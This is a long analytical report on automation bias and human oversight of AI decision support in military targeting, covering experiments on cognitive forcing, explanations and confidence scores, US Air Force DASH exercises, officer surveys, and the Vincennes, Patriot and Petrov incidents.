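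Commanders can probably still hold analysts accountable under a heavy workload, since they do not have to ask about all 400 nominations. A commander could pick five at random each day, including some that turned out well, and ask the analyst what he looked at. No experiment described here tested such spot checks, and none tested accountability on people who choose targets for a living. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, an experiment registered to run until December 2027, will hold people accountable for an AI tool's errors, but their task is forecasting product demand.

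### Deciding first, or being made to wait

In medicine, cognitive forcing techniques such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis interrupt quick judgements and make people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried the idea on 199 people working online with a simulated AI. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate to replace. The AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time.

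Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three forcing designs: they gave their own answer first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its advice straight away followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those with a forcing design. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent, still below the 49 percent that people with no AI got right on the same questions. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the two approaches did about equally well (56 and 57 percent).

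These averages imply that forcing designs prevent some errors but cause others. In 100 decisions, the AI would be wrong 25 times. People who saw its advice at once would follow 16 of those wrong suggestions, and people with a forcing design would follow 12. But the forcing group would also lose about four right answers among the other 75 decisions. Acceptance of wrong advice fell by a quarter and acceptance of right advice by only about 7 percent, so people became more discerning and not just more suspicious. Preventing one wrong strike for each additional missed target is worthwhile if a wrong strike is ten times as bad.

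The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but they would differ greatly in a targeting cell. A 30-second wait on each of 400 nominations would add three hours and 20 minutes to a shift. The button takes almost no time, but a tired analyst would probably click it every time. Giving one's own answer first takes as long as judging the image, and it is possible only when the analyst has something he can judge himself. He can say what is in a photograph before seeing the label, but he can't search 179 data sources to check whether he would have picked the same building.

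Participants who trusted or liked a design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. That is awkward for armed forces that choose software partly by asking users what they prefer. The benefit may also depend on how much a person enjoys hard thinking. People who enjoy it improved at the full task, which included choosing the best substitute for an ingredient, while others showed no significant gain. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient to replace.

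Forcing has not always worked. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations. Military buyers should give this failure more weight than the meal experiment, because judging whether a stranger is dangerous on incomplete evidence is closer to a strike decision than replacing the rice in a meal.

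A stricter approach keeps the machine's answer hidden while the person works. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a model answered with low confidence, including 76 it got wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers helped people on the questions it got right but did not meaningfully help on those it got wrong. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers did not show this difference. In the bakery case, a screen could show questions about what is on the roof and whether people are queuing outside before it shows the words "relay centre". Doing this for every nomination would be slow, but a targeting cell could do it for a random sample and for buildings where many people might be inside.

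### Explanations

Many engineers expect an officer who can see a program's reasons to notice when they are bad. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* by asking 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or all of these. The set-up resembles systems such as Maven, which combines video, radar and other sources.

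In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran similar comparisons on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the US law school admission test. They chose the questions so that the AI was right 60 percent of the time. The table gives results from both studies, with some percentages calculated from the published figures.

| Task and display | Wrong advice corrected (%) | Right advice accepted (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
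|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, verdict only | 44 | 68 | 62 |
| Used cars, with explanation | 40 | 72 | 64 |
| Used cars, with separate verdicts | 36 | 72 | 63 |
| Used cars, with both | 35 | 77 | 67 |
| Visual puzzles, with explanation | 16 | 84 | 57 |
| Visual puzzles, with probabilities | 38 | 76 | 61 |
| Logic questions, answer only | 28 | 63 | 49 |
| Logic questions, with AI explanation | 48 | 89 | 73 |
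| Logic questions, with probabilities | 35 | 55 | 47 |

Each addition to the used-car display made people agree with the AI more. That raised their accuracy, because the AI was usually right, but it did not help them find its mistakes. Separate verdicts significantly reduced the share of the AI's errors that people corrected. The effect of explanations on corrections was too small to distinguish from chance.

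In decisions about strikes, the fuller display could do more harm even though it makes people more accurate. Suppose accepting a wrong output is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Over 1,000 cases, people's mistakes would then do as much harm as 1,652 wrongly rejected outputs if they saw the verdict alone, and 1,780 if they also saw both additions.

Participants treated agreement between the photographs and the specifications as proof, but disagreement did not change their decisions. Mishra and colleagues had designed the AI to be equally accurate in both cases, so participants lost nothing by ignoring a disagreement. In a real targeting system, a conflict between radar and video may well be a warning, and these results suggest that displaying it would not be enough to make an analyst stop.

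The logic questions were the exception, as explanations there helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. The human-machine pairs were more accurate than the machine alone, which scored 60 percent. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference in accuracy was large. Readers can check a verbal argument line by line against the question, but to check an explanation of a visual puzzle they must solve much of the puzzle again. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, with 27 people, explanations of visual puzzles raised confidence but not accuracy.

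This fits five earlier studies with 731 participants, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A paragraph on why a roof antenna suggests a relay centre doesn't meet that condition if the analyst still has to hunt for the image. A link that opens the image with its date might meet it, and would take a few seconds per nomination. None of these studies had military participants.

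### Confidence scores

Displaying the machine's confidence does not reliably help either. On the logic questions, compared with showing the answer alone, showing probabilities led people to correct 7.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers and accept 7.5 points fewer of the right ones. They had apparently become more wary of the advice but no better at telling when it was wrong. Probabilities looked better on the visual puzzles, but the differences between displays were not significant, and the explanations and probabilities came from different models. In the meal experiment, a warning that appeared only when the AI's confidence was low made no significant difference. *Engaging with AI* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that confidence levels helped people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, though they still tended to follow wrong advice.

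Scores may be more useful for deciding which cases a person should look at. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5 percent instead of 60.5 if a rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever it scored well above the alternatives and kept the participant's answer otherwise. They derived the rule from the same participants' answers, so it needs testing on new data.

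Such a rule would suit a heavy workload because most nominations would never reach an analyst. But it depends on the machine reporting low confidence when it is wrong. The bakery scored 94 percent, so no analyst would have reviewed it.

### Training people to expect errors

One measure in Skitka's experiment with 144 students did reduce how often people followed wrong advice. The experimenters told a third group that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, described the two kinds of error this causes, and explained how to avoid them. These students followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. But they noticed no more of the events that the aid had missed. A warning can make people check the instructions an aid gives, but it doesn't direct their attention to events the aid misses.

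Skitka gives no figures for how these students treated correct instructions, so the students may have become more suspicious of all instructions. They also flew just after the training, so it is unknown whether a briefing still works months later on a night shift.

Telling people about a machine's errors works less well than letting them experience some. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which the AI deliberately gives doctors wrong advice. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, want armed forces to train and monitor AI operators continuously, as they already do with aircrew. Both proposals are sensible, but Christianson and colleagues' support for theirs comes from road safety and aviation, not from tests of people choosing targets.

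Training takes no time during a shift, so it is one of the few measures that would remain practical with hundreds of nominations a day. Its effect would probably fade if real errors were rare. An armed force could counter this by adding a few known errors to the daily queue, say four among 400 nominations, and telling analysts afterwards which ones they had missed. The software would have to remove every planted error before the list reached the colonel, because any that remained could get people killed.

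### A second reviewer, or a model told to object

In half of the crews in Skitka's experiment, the pilot had a co-pilot who shared responsibility for watching the instruments but also had multiplication problems to do. Only the pilot could press the buttons. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people flying alone. Skitka had warned of this possibility, citing a 1989 experiment in which people spotting brief flashes made more than twice as many mistakes in groups of three as they did alone, perhaps because each person left the watching to the others.

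That result casts doubt on the usual remedy of adding another signature, though the experiment tested a busy colleague at the same screen. A second analyst who judges the image without knowing the first one's decision might do better. But this would double the number of analysts needed, and a commander short of staff would be tempted to give the second one other work, as the experimenters did.

Mishra and colleagues summarise earlier research in which a second opinion that disagreed with an AI made people rely less on the AI, whether or not it was right. People relied too much on unanimous advice from a panel of AI advisers, and hesitated when the advisers disagreed widely. In these experiments, extra opinions mostly changed how much advice people accepted, without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

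*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) proposes using language models as devil's advocates that argue against an AI's explanations. If a model objects to every nomination, the analyst can learn only from the content of the objection, not from the fact that the model objected. A specific objection such as "This image is nine years old" is useful, but analysts would soon click past a fluent list of general doubts repeated 400 times a shift.

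A second model that flags a nomination only when it finds a specific problem would use the analyst's time better. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting, but spending two minutes on each of 400 nominations would take more than 13 hours per stage. Suppose that 40 of the 400 are wrong, and that the second model flags half of those and 5 percent of the right ones. The analyst then has 38 to examine, which takes about an hour and a quarter at the same pace.

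The second model does not flag the other 20 errors, and analysts may assume that anything unflagged is correct, much as students in the flight simulator relied on their aid to announce every event. A second model could therefore make people better at catching the errors it flags and worse at catching the rest. *What is Human in Judgment?*, a 2026 study of West Point cadets, notes that behavioural research on automation bias in military settings is limited. None of the experiments above tested any of these remedies on serving targeteers.

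## Exercises and surveys with military personnel

Armed forces test decision software on serving personnel in exercises that resemble real work much more closely than a student's flight simulator does. The US Air Force runs one such series, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. In each two-week sprint, programmers write software for part of the battle managers' job, and the battle managers try it in a simulated conflict.

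The first sprint, in April 2025, dealt with what a crew could and should do about something it has noticed, such as attacking or rescuing it. According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force press article, crews ran a scenario with their usual tools, then ran similar ones with the new software. Their average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been, and the colonel in charge said the software's errors were "on par with human error". But the crews worked without the software first, so part of the gain may be due to practice. Having half of them start with the software would have helped to separate the two effects.

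In the second DASH sprint, in July 2025, the software had to choose the best available weapon for a target. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs DASH, gave the results to The War Zone for its article *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes.

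By those figures, the software was 120 times faster and produced about three times as many plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, gave different figures in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), saying that it was 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. One airman there recalled that the task took about ten minutes without the software. The officers may have been describing different runs or measures. The accounts agree that the software was much faster, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

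The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Claude, however, said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave the example of software that chose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. Both statements can be true if people's plans also failed often. Ohlund said that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and estimated that a single fix would have raised this to over 90 percent.

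Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. A battle manager who spent five seconds on each solution would need over eight hours to read one program's output. In practice, people see the top of a ranked list, so the most useful figure would be how often the top few plans were valid, but the officials did not give it.

The third sprint, in September 2025, covered whole courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. American, Canadian and British operators took part. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that the software worked up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods and that 97 percent of the best program's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

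### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in one exercise, called MASH. One company's program proposed actions against a target, another's matched weapons to those actions, and a third's built the full plan. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and a week later could do five or six in that time. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the data were still being analyzed but early trends showed much faster decisions.

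Errors can accumulate when programs are chained together. If each of three programs is right 90 percent of the time, and one mistake spoils the plan, about 73 percent of plans come out right. The battle managers also saw the same screen whichever company's software was running. That makes the tools easier to use but could make it harder to learn which program tends to go wrong, and in what way.

Another round followed in July 2026, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. In the article, Henley mentions workload data and software that measured each run in real time, but gives no figures for speed or validity.

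| Round | Task for the software | Speed | Quality of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Propose actions | Decision time fell to about a seventh | Software errors on par with people's |
| July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | On par with people; about 70% valid for one program |
| September 2025 | Draft full courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best program, 48% for people |
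| May 2026 | All three tasks together | Five or six tasks in the time of one, according to one captain | No figure given |
| July 2026 | Propose actions and draft courses of action | No figure given | No figure given |

### What the DASH figures leave out

The comparison sets the best of seven teams' programs, at 97 percent, against people in general, at 48 percent. Choosing the top program after the results are in inflates its score. If seven equally good programs each produced valid plans 90 percent of the time, and judges marked 30 plans from each, the top program would score about 97 percent on average through luck alone. Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 percent. A fairer test would be to choose the best program in one set of scenarios and report its score in another, next to the score of the best human crew.

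Weather is a more serious omission because it caused the error that Claude described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed. A program that still ignored cloud when choosing an infrared weapon might not have been marked down for it.

The human score also needs explaining, since half of the professionals' plans failed. One likely reason is that DASH scenarios include ships, satellites and Army missile batteries as well as aircraft. After the second sprint, a staff sergeant told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Software can help him by suggesting a satellite he would not have thought of, but if he doesn't know what the satellite can do, he is less likely to notice when the suggestion is wrong.

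Officials stress that a person will check the plans, but the published accounts do not report how often operators caught bad ones. They must have caught some, since in May 2026 their job included looking for flaws in the software's logic and reporting them to the developers sitting behind them. This helps improve the software, but operators assigned to find faults will probably find more of them than operators assigned to win the battle.

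The missing rate matters more as the software improves. By the earlier formula, when 70 percent of plans are valid, a useful reviewer must be just over twice as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one. When 97 percent are valid, the reviewer must be more than 32 times as likely. Planting known errors in the runs would show whether crews reach these ratios.

The accounts do record growing trust. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began the third sprint as a sceptic but came to see some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions". She said these were imperfect but a good foundation, and that this increased her trust. Her view is reasonable if she could tell which parts needed work. But press officers chose which participants to quote, and Nguyen had used the software for two weeks at most.

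### Experts and language models in the same wargame

DASH judges could mark a plan as valid or invalid, but many military decisions have no agreed right answer, so researchers can only compare what people and machines choose. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams advised the president on how to use a new AI-enabled weapon, then had to respond after it misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams of advisers.

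GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates that were not significantly different from the experts', compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. This is a weak test of agreement with only 48 human teams. The count also treats every action as equally important, though a disagreement about opening fire matters more than one about domestic intelligence. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon handle targeting.

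Oddly, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when its briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. When Lamparth and colleagues described some simulated advisers as pacifists and others as aggressive sociopaths, it made no significant difference to the result. The simulated discussions kept what they call a "farcical harmony", which a staff officer who asks such a model to stage a debate could mistake for a real consensus.

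These models are long out of date, so the experts' behaviour is of more lasting interest than the models' preferences. Some teams learned that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and some had well-trained crews and others did not. Neither difference significantly changed what the teams recommended. With about a dozen teams in each combination, the game could have detected only a large effect, but one might have expected telling experts that a weapon often misses to have a large effect.

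Since the experts and the models never saw each other's answers, the game does not show whether an expert would spot a model's bad advice.

### What officers and cadets report

Officers do care about accuracy when asked directly. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine scenarios in which the Army uses a new AI technology in a large war, and rated their trust in the technology. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the scenarios, such as the technology's purpose, its precision and the number of civilian casualties. This design, called a conjoint survey, shows how much each feature affects people's answers without asking them to explain their reasons.

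On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a person and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more under international regulation than under none. Whether China or Russia had the same technology made no clear difference to trust.

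Civilian casualties affected trust the most, with average trust falling to 0.47 at the highest casualty level. One officer refused to trust a system that killed one or two thousand civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that AI was a big part of the future.

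The officers' answers mix confidence in a machine with approval of its results. An officer may give a system a low rating because it kills too many people, even if it works exactly as designed. The scenarios also gave the death toll in advance, which no one approving a strike on the relay centre could know. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the officers read about technology that Army forces use in the field. The findings therefore apply more directly to weapons and surveillance than to software that drafts plans for a general. Lushenko acknowledges that a survey cannot reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

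There is less evidence from other countries. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers weighed much the same considerations as the Americans. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, he notes that research on Australian and Korean soldiers describes their attitudes to AI but does not specifically address trust in working with machines or test what causes those attitudes.

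In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin measured both trust and behaviour among 236 West Point cadets, who completed the aircraft identification task from the earlier nine-country experiment. They compared the cadets with 702 participants in that experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. The two groups scored almost the same on an index of trust in AI, 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the comparison group. Yet the cadets worried more about AI's dangers, and on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the comparison group agreed.

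When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for other differences. (The paper's better-known figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, appear to include rounds in which the AI was right.) The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft, scoring 77 percent during practice against the public's 52 percent, but the gap in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

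The researchers suggest that West Point's training explains the gap, but concede that they cannot prove it. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed bad advice, which counts somewhat against lessons about AI being the reason. The public also did the task in 2022, before ChatGPT, whereas the cadets did it in 2025. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

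The paper's other main finding, that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice, is less secure. The paper reports that people in both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time. The researchers say they limited this analysis to cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they had an AI adviser (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44 percent of them with AI). If the analysis included all of those rounds, a cadet who was right from the start, had the AI's support and kept the same answer would be counted as having rejected its advice.

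The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or machine, as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent). Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In service it usually would be, because testing should make software more reliable. In the experiment, though, the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the adviser described as tested was no better than the other. The cadets were responding to the description, and every supplier will want to describe its product the same way.

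### Whom people blame

An officer deciding whether to overrule software may also wonder how others will judge the decision afterwards. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) studied such judgements by asking respondents to evaluate a vignette, a short invented story, in which a missile strike on a terrorist compound would endanger a child and cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. The decision fell to a human drone pilot in one version, an autonomous drone in another and an AI agent in a third.

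Seventy-two percent of respondents were comfortable judging the AI morally. Respondents thought the human pilot and the machines should make the same choice, but they blamed the pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and made less of that distinction for the machines. Malle and colleagues attribute this to people seeing the pilot as part of a chain of command, where a pilot who launches has the backing of superiors and one who cancels does not. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021), a later review of such research, likewise concludes that people apply the same norms to humans and machines that make life-and-death decisions.

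In these stories nobody follows or overrides a machine's advice, so they apply to decision support only by analogy. The analyst in the bakery case resembles the pilot more than the drone. If he approves a nomination that turns out to be a bakery, he can point to the software and to the colonel who signed, but if he rejects one that everyone expects him to approve and it turns out to be a real relay centre, the mistake is his alone. To test this, researchers could give officers four versions of one story, in which the analyst either follows or overrides the software and is either right or wrong. Officers would be better respondents than the public because they sit on the boards that decide promotions.

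Machine advice may also change how responsible people feel. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, an experiment listed by Belgium's Royal Military Academy, participants made moral decisions without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative AI. The AI's input influenced their decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI. An indirect measure of their sense of control rose in morally difficult situations, so the responsibility people report may not match what they feel while acting. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre raises the concern that soldiers who can blame a decision aid will take less care.

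### Relying on software one does not trust

Lushenko (2023) reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve of AI technologies they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. The West Point cadets, by contrast, relied on AI less than their stated trust would suggest. They reported as much trust in AI as the public did but followed its bad advice about half as often. Across cadets and the public, scores on the trust index did not predict whether a person followed wrong advice.

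Part of the explanation is that surveys measure attitudes to AI in general, while an officer on duty has to judge a single output. An officer with serious doubts about AI can still have no doubts about the label it gives a particular photograph.

Relying on a machine one distrusts can also be sensible if it does better than one would alone. Suppose a battle manager's own plans are valid 48 percent of the time, and she believes the software's are valid 70 percent of the time. She would be right not to trust the software, since nearly a third of its plans are bad, but she would still do better by following it than by working alone, and she would save a quarter of an hour.

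Military personnel often have no practical alternative to using AI. The War Zone describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. He could act on his distrust because he had a switch and knew how to fly without the assistant. An analyst with 400 nominations to clear has no such option, and Lushenko notes that even senior officers may have to adopt AI if their superiors order it.

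Finally, officers may rely on a machine because they trust the people around it. Lushenko's respondents trusted AI more when a person shared control, and officers interviewed about DASH repeatedly named the human in the loop as the safeguard. This works if that person checks the machine's output. But the analyst may approve a doubtful nomination because the colonel will look at it later, and the colonel may sign because the analyst has already looked. The bakery would then stay on the list, even though both could honestly say in a survey that they do not trust the software.

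## Older incidents: the Vincennes, the Patriot batteries and the 1983 false alarm

In 1988 the officers of the US Navy cruiser Vincennes relied on one another in much this way, and shot down an airliner that their computer had tracked correctly. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles hit the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board. The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his team based on testimony and on the tapes of Aegis, the ship's radar and combat computer system.

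### How the crew came to believe in a dive

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a system in which an aircraft's transponder answers a radio query with a code. The airliner gave a civilian code throughout its flight, but one operator on the Vincennes briefly saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. His equipment queried aircraft at a set distance, which did not change as the aircraft he had selected moved. For almost 90 seconds it kept querying the area near the airport, so the military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground there.

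The Aegis tapes show the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet. But 20 to 30 seconds before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, a sailor serving as tactical information coordinator began telling the officers over the internal voice circuit that it was descending. The large screens in front of Rogers could not display altitude, but the coordinator's own small display would have shown the aircraft climbing.

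Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which the coordinator was so sure he was watching an attack that he unconsciously made the numbers fit. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and the aircraft was not answering radio warnings. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have read out distances, which were falling, and his listeners might have mistaken them for altitudes. Memories were unreliable afterwards, and one supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

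The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers a different explanation. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched it to 4131, the number a nearby frigate was using, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up in the data link between ships, but his timeline mentions an operator who selected 4474 shortly before the launch and found an aircraft 110 miles away doing 448 knots. The airliner was flying at about 385 knots, and the Vincennes later reported its speed as 445. The explanation therefore accounts well for the wrong speed, but it is less convincing on the repeated reports of a dive, because the coordinator had been giving the airliner's correct altitude until moments earlier.

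In either version, the crew was not following an incorrect output. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. The design still contributed, and Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding altitude to the large screens and find a way to make the IFF setting follow the selected aircraft. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that the blame fell on the operators. That account leaves out both design problems and makes the crew something of a moral crumple zone.

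Several people could have caught the error. Rogers depended on an air-warfare adviser who had the altitude on his console but did not look at it. The adviser said of the sailors who reported the dive, "I had no reason to doubt them." Someone else in the room called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. To strengthen the adviser's post, Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer into it, but this left a less experienced officer in the old job and removed a second check.

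The clearest case of too much trust in Aegis was on the nearby frigate Sides, which did not have the system. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* recounts that the frigate's captain, David Carlson, correctly thought the contact had not behaved like a combat aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with Aegis, had a better picture than he did.

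Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up most of his attention. One gun had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that books fell off the desks. He also had a recent example of the opposite mistake in the frigate Stark, which had failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft in 1987 and lost 37 sailors.

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action, but General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, sent the adviser a letter of censure for passing on the altitude without checking it. Crist thought the report of a dive might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was, and the defense secretary withdrew the letter on Crowe's advice. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* points out that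 Crowe himself had at first told the public that the airliner was diving outside its air corridor. The Navy later awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit for his period in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

People followed a machine's mistake in 2003, when the US Army's Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot fires only with an operator's authorisation in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft flew.

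On the night of 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software labelled it an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the software's criteria covered such missiles worldwide and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both airmen died. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

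The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew also had very little to check the label against, whereas the students in the flight simulator could have checked their gauges. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display.

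Clark and McLemore (2019), in *The Devil You Know*, write that the Army was running its Patriots in an automated mode that could fire without a human. For the Tornado shootdown, the British inquiry's account that the crew decided to launch is better evidence, because the inquiry had the witness statements.

After that shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before the batteries fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that the system could not shoot. According to Hawley, radar interference in early April produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, one fired at once. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor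 killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The precaution taken after the first accident had turned a routine instruction into permission to fire. The tactical director had either forgotten or never known which mode the batteries were in, so he could not foresee how the machine would respond to his order. This was a failure of what Johnson and colleagues call predictability.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights in the campaign and nine engagements of Iraqi missiles, at least eight of them successful. Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,000 flights, but two of the eleven targets it engaged, or 18 percent, were friendly. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, a system can be right about nearly every aircraft and still be wrong in a large share of its alarms. Crews who always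 trusted the system would not have improved its accuracy on those eleven engagements. By the earlier formula, a human check would have done so if the crews were more than 4.5 times as likely to reject a wrong engagement as a right one.

US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and disciplined nobody. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its officials attributed the misidentification to the British aircraft's failed IFF. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, most of them on the American side or in joint planning. After the F/A-18 was shot down, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and a product of hindsight.

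Hawley warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, so he has some stake in the view that the Army's faith in automation was to blame. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion. It judged that a largely automatic system whose operators were trained to trust the software suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft.

### Petrov and the five missiles

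Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty on 26 September 1983 in a bunker near Moscow, where Soviet officers monitored satellites designed to detect American missile launches. Shortly after midnight the system reported one launch, then four more. Tensions were already high, according to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), because the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board three weeks earlier and the country was on alert for retaliation. Petrov told his superiors that the warning was false. Soviet investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames.

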